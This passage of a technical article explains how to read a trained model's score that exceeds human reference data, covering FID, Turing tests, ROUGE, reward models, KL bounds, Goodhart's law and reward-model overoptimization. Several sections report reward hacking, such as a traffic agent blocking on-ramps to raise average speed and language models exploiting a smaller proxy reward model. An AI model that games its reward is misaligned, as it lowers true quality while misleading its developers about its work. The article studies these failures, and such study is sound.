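# When a trained model scores higher than human data on the metric it was trained for

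## Human data as a yardstick for trained models

Models that generate text or images learn from examples people produced, and developers usually judge the output against more examples of the same sort. Sometimes the model's output scores higher than the human examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a model whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to those the posters wrote. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) trained image generators that beat real photographs on FID, the most widely used automatic measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, but people who compared the two still preferred the photographs.

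The *target metric* is the score that training improves, either directly or because developers try many versions of a model and keep those that score well. *True quality* is what the designers want, and the target metric measures it imperfectly. The *reference distribution* is the whole body of human-written texts or real photographs used as the standard, including its natural mix of good and bad examples. The *reference score* is the reference distribution's result on a metric, measured in the same way as the model's. A model *outscores* the reference when its result on the target metric is better than the reference score.

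### How training takes a model past its data

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws from those probabilities. In *imitation training*, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, developers use human-written texts and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token the writer chose. The model generates no text at this stage (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

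How close the copy comes is a matter of *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a human distribution P and a model Q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\right]$$

that is, the average, over human texts, of how much more probable each text is under P than under Q on a log scale. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. Imitation training minimises the average of −log Q(x) over human texts, which is KL(P‖Q) plus a constant that the model cannot change. The best possible outcome is therefore an exact copy of the human distribution, careless passages included.

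If a model reproduced the distribution of human texts exactly, a judge comparing a random text from each would prefer the model's half the time, whatever the judge's tastes. The model's average on any other metric would also match the human average, apart from sampling noise. Models trained to imitate human texts often do worse. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, one large supervised model won only 43% of its comparisons with the human summaries. The researchers give several reasons. Imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, it puts probability on poor human examples as well as good ones, and a model writing on its own can drift into passages unlike anything in its training data.

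To exceed human data on a metric, developers need some signal about which outputs are better. The simplest way to use one is *best-of-n selection*, in which they generate n answers, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. If the model exactly matches the human distribution and no scores tie, the n answers and one human text are n + 1 draws from the same source, so the human text scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1). With n = 16, the selected answer outscores the human text 94% of the time. This holds for any scorer, even one that assigns each text an arbitrary number, as long as the same scorer is used for both the selection and the final comparison.

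Usually the scorer is a *reward model*, a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. People read a prompt x with two answers and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human summaries averaged zero. On that scale the reference score is 0, and any model with a positive average outscores it.

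*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) builds the same signal into the model itself. Developers start from an imitation-trained model, collect comparisons and fit a reward model. Then they let the language model write answers and adjust it so that high-reward answers become more likely. They normally subtract a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Lambert derives the distribution that this procedure aims at:

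$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The method multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If the starting model exactly copied the human data, the trained model would have a higher average reward than the human data unless every answer earned the same reward. The method is built to produce a high score on the reward model, so that score alone doesn't show whether true quality also rose.

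*Optimization pressure* is how far training or selection has moved a model from its starting point, usually measured by the KL divergence between the two. Best-of-n moves the model by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 with natural logarithms. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where improving the target metric stops improving true quality.

On some metrics, the best a trained model can do is match the human data, but on others a developer should hope for more than a tie.

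### Closeness to the data

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. It compares the averages and spread of the features that Inception-v3, an image classifier, extracts from each set. Lower is better. New photographs do not score zero, because two samples of photographs never have exactly the same statistics. Yang and colleagues measured 1.68 for 50,000 real images held out of the training set, and a perfect generator would score about the same. If a generator scores well below that, the statistics of its images are closer to those of the training photographs than the statistics of new photographs are. Being "more realistic than real" does not explain such a score.

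The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, also measures closeness, but with people in place of the classifier. In the three-party version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, then decides which is the human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran about a thousand five-minute games with psychology undergraduates and workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games (69% among undergraduates and 76% on Prolific). Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the interrogators were not simply guessing. In a repeat with fifteen-minute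 games, the newer GPT-5 won 59%, a barely statistically significant lead.

The reference score here is 50% by design, since two equally convincing witnesses would split the games. In a two-party version, where the interrogator talks to one witness and decides what it is, researchers have to measure the reference score. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that people judged real humans to be human only 67% of the time and GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. GPT-4 therefore trailed humans by 13 percentage points, whereas assuming a human score of 100% would have put the gap at 46.

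A 73% win rate is a strange result on a test of indistinguishability, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 would have found the real human in 73% of those games. The conversations did differ in some way that interrogators could detect, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit the interrogator's idea of an AI, and a machine can do both better than a person. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would.

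Selection also played a part. Jones and Bergen chose the two models and the persona that performed best in an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts, while the human witnesses had no comparable preparation. They suggest that people might have done equally well if told to role-play the same character. They also defend the result as a pass because people differ in how human they seem, and some would beat most others. That defence supports the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for one unusually convincing person, but not the claim that it faithfully copies people in general, since a faithful copy would win half its games.

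### Overlap with one reference text

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a text a human wrote for the same input. An output gets the maximum score only by reproducing that text, and a second competent writer would score far below it. If the reference reads "the storm closed the airport" and another editor writes "flights stopped because of the storm", only two of the five reference words match, even though neither editor has made a mistake.

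The fair comparison is between the model's overlap with the reference and a second human's overlap with the same reference. Even then, a model can score higher without writing better. Expected overlap is highest for the output closest to how people typically word things, and a model can learn to produce that output, while each human writer departs from it in some way. A score above the human-to-human figure shows conformity to common wording. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE and for their reward model, people preferred the summaries optimized for the reward model.

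### Judged quality

Developers who use preference votes and reward models intend the trained model to exceed the human reference texts. Those texts are often whatever was available, and a Reddit poster's one-line summary was never meant to be the best possible one. Judges can also recognise work that they could not have produced. Lambert says a core reason preference data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons can therefore provide information about answers better than the human examples, and imitation training cannot use that information.

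A tie on this scale means a 50% share of votes, or equal average reward. A higher result indicates better quality to the extent that the judgments follow true quality. With a reward model, people may prefer something that is not better, and the model may also mispredict what people prefer. A *held-out metric*, a measure of the same quality that played no part in training or choosing the model, can catch the reward model's mispredictions. Fresh votes from people are the obvious candidate, but they stop being held out once a developer uses them to decide which models to keep.

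### Outcomes checked from outside

Some tasks, such as Go, have a result that does not depend on anyone's taste, because the rules determine the winner. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks*, a review article, lists AlphaGo among the systems that brought machine performance up to the human level. Because AlphaGo's only task was to win, its performance could be judged without comparing its moves with human moves.

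In computer-checked mathematics, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the program accepts a proof that no human had managed to find, the proof is a success, however much it differs from human work.

A high score can still mislead if the checker has a flaw. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so if the theorem was mistranslated, a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. Software tests are weaker still, since a program can pass a short list of tests by storing the expected answers. In these domains, doubts about a high score should focus on the checker. Once the checker is sound, comparing the score with human data adds little.

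### Features with a best value in the middle

Some features, such as a summary's length or an assistant's agreement with the user, are better in larger amounts only up to a point, and the value measured in human data gives a rough idea of where that point is. A summary can be too short to include the main point or too long to save the reader time, and an assistant is of little use if it always agrees or always disagrees.

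Text likelihood is the least obvious example. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested whether the text to which a good language model gives the highest probability is also the best text. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They compared these with human text on perplexity, which is lower when a text is more probable. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to choosing, on average, among 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted how often a text ended in a phrase that repeated at least three times.

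| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at every step (greedy) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Search for the most probable text (beam search) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Drawing from the model's full probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. Its output was far more probable than human writing but much worse, repeating the same phrase over and over. Each repetition made another one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human writing is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep moving to less predictable words when they write informatively.

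Another, simpler reason is statistical. Even a perfect imitator's most probable text could be quite unlike the texts it normally produces. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the single most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every actual run contains some tails. A developer who searches for the most probable text is therefore no longer imitating anyone.

Text can also be too improbable. Sampling from GPT-2's full probabilities produced text with a perplexity well above that of human text and passages that made little sense, which a perfect imitator would not have produced. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to a long tail of unlikely tokens, each rare but together common enough to make a text incoherent. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p. Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023)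 later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is one the true distribution allows, though it also removes some legitimate tokens.

Matching human text on one feature, such as perplexity, does not rule out other faults. Plain sampling could also reach the human perplexity with an adjusted temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities), but it had trouble with coherence.

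Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) later found a similar pattern in models trained on preferences. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Raising the likelihood of the better answers did not reliably raise the models' win rate against rival systems, and sometimes lowered it. Somewhat lower likelihood made the output more varied, but too low a likelihood made it erratic. Because a reward model judged the output, the finding that the best likelihood is somewhere in the middle is more certain than its exact value.

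### Outscoring and overshoot

The beam search figures show two differences from human text. Beam search looks for high-likelihood text, and its output scored far higher on likelihood than human writing did. It also produced more repetition as a by-product, 28.94% compared with 0.28% in human text. Both are examples of *overshoot*, which means that the output shows more of some feature than the reference distribution does, whether or not that feature was the target. The excess likelihood also counts as outscoring, because likelihood was the target, and it counts as overshoot because the best likelihood is an intermediate value.

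People preferred the model's summaries to the ones the Reddit posters wrote, but the model's summaries also tended to be longer, although the developers were trying to improve quality. It is unclear whether people preferred them because of the extra length. It is also unclear whether the extra length was a fault, since the posters may have written less than a reader needs. The human average is a sensible place to start looking for the best value of a feature such as length, but the best value is sometimes a little beyond it.

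A developer needs a held-out metric to find out whether outscoring reflects higher true quality, but can detect overshoot by counting the feature in the model's output and in the human data. To help explain the score, the developer can then compare model outputs and human examples that have the same amount of the feature and see how much of the model's lead remains.

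## What a score above the human range proves and what it does not

If a model's average score is better than the human average by more than sampling noise can explain, its outputs do not follow the human distribution, because a model that matched that distribution would have the same average score. The size of the gap also sets a minimum on how far the model's distribution is from the human one, but it does not show whether the model's outputs are better.

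### How far the model must have moved

The minimum comes from the *data-processing inequality*, the information theory result that applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. Scoring is a procedure that reduces each text to one number, which can hide differences between the model's texts and human texts but cannot create any. The divergence between the two sets of scores is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between the two sets of texts.

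Suppose the human scores s follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the human mean. Let the model's mean be k. For any number λ, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{human}) \;\ge\; \lambda k - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[e^{\lambda s}\big] \;=\; \lambda k - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is largest when λ = k, so the divergence is at least k²/2. This divergence averages over the model's texts, whereas imitation training minimises the one that averages over human texts. If the model's mean is one standard deviation above the human mean, the divergence is at least 0.5 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. At two standard deviations the minimum is 2 nats, and at three it is 4.5. At 2 nats, a typical text from the model is about seven times as probable under the model as under the human distribution.

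Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same inequality to bound how much training can raise a model's average score. If extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, moving a model by a given KL divergence can raise its average score by at most √(2σ²·KL), whatever the training algorithm. Best-of-16 selection moves a model by at most 1.84 nats, so it can raise the average score by at most 1.92 standard deviations.

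None of this shows harm. A model that scores two standard deviations *below* the human mean has also moved by at least 2 nats. The same is true of a model that writes only what the best human writers would write, and of one that ends every text with a phrase the scorer overrates.

The k²/2 figure also depends on the human scores having thin tails. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence. Suppose human scores exceed any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Their standard deviation is 0.87, and one text in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that writes such texts twice in a thousand attempts, and otherwise copies people, raises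 its average by about 3 points, or 3.5 standard deviations. Its KL divergence from the human distribution is only 0.03 nats, whereas the same gap would require 6 nats if human scores were normally distributed. Before using the formula, a developer should check whether the whole range of scores has shifted or a few enormous scores account for the gap.

### Best-of-16 with an imperfect scorer

The metric can be written as M = T + E, where T is true quality and E is the metric's error. Suppose a developer uses best-of-16 selection, drawing 16 outputs from a generator that copies the human distribution exactly and keeping the one with the highest M. If M is normally distributed, the selected outputs score on average 1.77 standard deviations above the human mean.

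In the simplest case, quality and error are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The metric is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and selection raises it by about 2.5 points. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that increase on average, or about 1.25 points.

If the error has some other variance, the gain in quality is

$$1.77 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}}$$

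which is 1.77 times the standard deviation of quality times the correlation between the metric and quality. If the error variance is 9, the correlation is only 0.32. Selection then raises the metric by 5.6 points and quality by 0.56, so the score exaggerates the improvement tenfold, but there is still an improvement.

The selected output also beats human text less often on true quality than on the metric. If true quality and metric error have equal variances, the selected output scores higher than a random human text 94% of the time but is better only about 83% of the time. If the error is also normal and independent of quality, choosing from more candidates keeps raising both the score and the quality, so there is no overoptimization.

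### Errors that cancel the gain or reverse it

Now suppose one output in a hundred contains a glitch that adds a random bonus of up to a million points, unrelated to quality. A set of 16 outputs contains no glitch 85% of the time, and selection then works as before. The other 15% of the time, a glitched output is selected, and its quality is no better than average. The expected gain falls from 1.25 to about 1.06. With 1,000 candidates, at least one glitch is almost certain, and the gain disappears. As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the selected output rises and then falls back to average, while its score keeps rising.

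*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds the same pattern in a more general model, where quality can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the distribution of the error varies. With exponential error, quality rose and then levelled off as the required score increased. With error that followed a heavy-tailed power law, quality rose, fell sharply and ended at the average for unselected outputs. Once the required score is far above what quality alone could produce, every output that reaches it has a huge error, and its quality is a matter of chance. Even a high correlation between metric and quality gives little protection in this case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive.

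Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards that the larger model gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. An automated search for token sequences with extreme rewards found little worth exploiting: a language model that produced the best one 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Light-tailed rewards make light-tailed error likely but do not guarantee it. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorems also require error to be independent of quality, which they expect is not true in practice.

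Dependence matters because an output can gain score by giving up quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, then under strong selection each extra point on the metric changes expected quality by

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

This is negative only if c is below −a, and then the metric is already negatively correlated with quality among ordinary outputs. For example, with a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, best-of-16 selection raises the metric by 4.3 points and lowers quality by 0.7. Comparing the metric with careful judgments of ordinary human texts would reveal this negative correlation before training.

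A metric that works on ordinary texts can therefore cause a loss only if its relationship with quality changes among high-scoring outputs. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, worse outputs tend to have larger errors, and the errors are heavy-tailed. Selecting for the metric then drives quality to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so checking the metric for bias and typical error would reveal no problem. But the error's tail grows heavier as quality falls, and expected quality still goes to minus infinity as selection tightens.

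Limited effort can produce the same reversal without any randomness. For example, a writer might divide one unit of effort between style and fact-checking. Each adds the square root of the effort spent on it to the quality of the writing, but the metric measures only style.

| Share of effort spent on style | Metric | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.34 |
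| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Starting from 20%, training on the metric improves the writing at first, because style had been neglected. Past 50%, every further gain on the metric reduces accuracy more than it improves style. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studies the general problem, in which a metric leaves out some of the attributes that people value and all the attributes depend on the same limited resources. Continued optimization moves resources away from the omitted attributes until those attributes reach their lowest possible levels.

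### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

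- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for favourable error, as in the best-of-16 example with normal error. Every inexact metric has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimization reaches outputs unlike those on which the metric and quality went together. Longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, yet stop being better beyond the lengths found there.
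- *Causal*: the metric and quality share a cause, and a change raises the metric without acting on that cause. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding adds only length.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment.

These mechanisms can occur together. Regressional effects make a score overstate the gain in quality, but they never lower quality when the error is independent and normal. A fall in quality therefore points to one of the other mechanisms or to error with a different distribution.

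*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* in a way that separates a reasonable metric that fails under optimization from one that was never any good. The definition uses a *base policy*, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as human driving or the output of an imitation-trained language model. The metric must correlate positively with the true reward across the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for that metric earns less true reward than the base policy.

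In a traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the metric is average speed. When humans drive, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. A system trained to maximise average speed used the automated cars to block the on-ramps, which left the motorway clear and the cars on the ramps stationary. In a language-model experiment from the same paper, a larger reward model supplied the true reward, and the language model was trained to maximise the score from a smaller one. Without a KL penalty, training lowered the true reward from the base model's 16.37 to 9.16. With the usual penalty, the true reward rose slightly, to 16.81.

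If the base policy is the human reference distribution, a model counts as reward hacking when it scores higher than people on the metric but its true quality is lower than theirs. Overoptimization is a broader category that also includes models trained well past their peak in true quality that still write better than people, which are not reward hacking by this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between metric and true quality under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

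$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in metric} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² (chi-squared divergence) is another measure of how far the model has moved, with a heavier charge than KL for outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Mroueh shows that χ² for best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.26 for n = 16. If the metric scores are normal, the gain in the metric is 1.77, and the right-hand side is positive whenever r exceeds about 0.76. Best-of-16 selection with such a metric must improve average quality, whatever form the error takes. For best-of-1,000 the required correlation is about 0.99.

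The guarantee is cautious because it covers the worst possible error. In the example with equal variances, r was 0.71 and the formula rules out only losses greater than 0.2 standard deviations, but the actual result was a gain of 1.25. The guarantee still shows why a correlation high enough for light selection may be too low for heavy selection.

### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted

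*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in language models. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen people's preference for summaries fall after too much training against a reward model, but using human judges to measure preference throughout training would have been expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

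The gold score rose and then fell as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, increased. The researchers fitted one curve in d for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β in these curves depend on the reward model and its training data. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| Method | Gold score | Peak at d = | Height of peak | Back to starting level at d = |
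|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β·exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

By these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and successfully tested it up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

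Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, and their gold scores peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mostly to regressional effects and the β term mostly to extremal ones, because independent normal error could not have made the gold score fall.

One riddle from their data, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how untidy a single case can be:

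| n | Subject of the selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is a sponge, but the gold model gave the pothole a higher score. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. It does not cover the large model's errors or cases where people choose an answer that only looks right.

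In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. They repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human judges. They then trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Both methods practically eliminated overoptimization for best-of-n over the range they tested, up to n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to achieve this.

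That result qualifies an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty worked only like stopping early, with no better gold score for a given divergence, though they suspected this depended on their settings. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization with a single reward model noticeably reduced performance. With an ensemble, a penalty one-twentieth as large was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance.

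Theory explains part of the shape. Mroueh's limit accounts for proxy scores that grow roughly in line with √KL, and the same paper derives a tighter upper limit on the gold score for cases where the proxy's overestimate grows as the model moves away from its starting point. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also finds that the gain in true reward is at most on the order of √KL. These results limit the possible improvement but don't predict where a particular model will peak. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which an agent that optimizes without limit would push expected human value below a catastrophic level, even if it had passed an idealised check on its values. The paper favours designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of always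 taking the top one.

### Where the turning point lies

The reference score does not appear in any of these formulas. Gao and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the starting model's average. The peak depends on α and β, which change with the reward model's size, the amount of data and the optimization method. Human texts could score anywhere on that scale without moving the peak.

Retraining the reward model moves the peak, however. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at k times its original d. The human texts and their quality have not changed, but the model can now be optimized much further before it gets worse.

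In the example of the writer with limited effort, quality can peak above or below the human score. If people spend 20% of their effort on style, a model can improve on them until it spends 50%, where it scores well above them on the metric. If people already spend 50%, any model that outscores them by shifting effort to style is worse. If they spend 80%, a model that starts at 20% passes its best point before it matches the human score. A developer who stopped at the human score would stop too early in the first case and too late in the last. With independent normal error, there is no such peak.

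The exception is a metric of closeness to the data, such as FID, where a perfect model would tie.

A reward model's reliability depends on the outputs in its training comparisons, which in the experiments by Gao and colleagues all came from the language model. It therefore need not become unreliable as soon as outputs leave the human range. That range matters more when human texts are the only evidence that a metric works. If scores are normally distributed, a sample of 10,000 human texts contains about 230 that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, enough to check whether such texts are better. It will probably contain none beyond four standard deviations. A model that scores that high may be excellent, but the human sample provides no direct evidence either way.

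### How strong the evidence is

Since the gap alone cannot settle whether quality rose, it is natural to treat it as evidence and ask how much it should change a developer's mind. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{better} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{not better} \mid \text{gap})} = \frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{not better})} \times \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{better})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{not better})}$$

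A high score is weaker evidence that a model is better than humans when the model was trained to raise that score. The following example uses invented percentages. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's texts are better than the human texts. The model then wins a blind comparison by a wide margin, with judges who played no part in training or selection. If 60% of better models would win by that much and only 5% of the others would, the odds that this one is better rise to 12 to 1. Now suppose the same gap appears instead on the reward model that the developer trained against for thousands of steps. Training raises that score whether or not the model is better, so perhaps 99% of better models would show the gap, but so would 90% of the others. The odds would then be only 1.1 to 1.

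How much such a score proves also depends on the metric. A long run of wins at Go is strong evidence of skill, because hardly any weaker player would achieve one. But an FID far better than that of new photographs should make a developer less confident that the generator is faithful.

A larger gap can also be weaker evidence of quality than a smaller one. In the example with glitches, an output that scores 3 almost certainly contains no glitch and has an expected quality of 1.5, while an output that scores 300,000 certainly contains one and has an expected quality of zero.

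KL divergence can help a developer judge how much optimization produced a score, but only when comparing models trained by the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score, while the corresponding gold scores were fairly similar. A model with high KL divergence may have changed in many ways unrelated to the metric, so a developer cannot use the divergence directly to calculate how much to discount the score.

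## Summaries that beat the human-written reference

A summarization dataset usually pairs each text with one human-written summary, the reference. Researchers at first rewarded models for reproducing the reference's wording. When they later asked people to choose between a model's summary and the reference, people often chose the model's.

### Training on ROUGE

ROUGE, the word-overlap score for summaries, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. A common form of ROUGE-1 is

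$$100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in summary} + \text{words in reference}}$$

and the other versions have similar formulas. If the reference is "the storm closed the airport", three possible summaries score as follows:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| flights stopped because of the storm | 36 | 22 | 36 |
| the storm opened the airport | 80 | 50 | 80 |
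| airport the closed storm the | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Only the first is a good summary, but it has the lowest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The second is false and the third is not a sentence. A model that imitates human writing will rarely produce anything like the third, so this weakness in ROUGE may do little harm until someone trains a model to raise its ROUGE score.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to raise its ROUGE-L score on CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset of news articles whose references are the bullet-point highlights published with them. They started from a model trained by imitation. For each article, the model produced one summary by always choosing the most probable next word and another by sampling words from its probabilities. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L of the two and less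 likely if it had the lower. They trained a third model on a weighted sum of this objective and imitation. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on scales from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

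Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. The resulting summaries often broke down into fragments towards the end. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, began with a good sentence but later read "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

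Readers rated the model trained on both ROUGE and imitation highest. Human writers seldom produce strings of fragments, so the imitation objective penalizes them, much as a KL penalty would. ROUGE was therefore useful as part of the training signal, although training on it alone made the summaries worse.

This is overoptimization, but it is not evidence that the model outscored human writers, because Paulus and colleagues did not report how closely a second person's summary would have matched the reference.

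### Training on people's preferences

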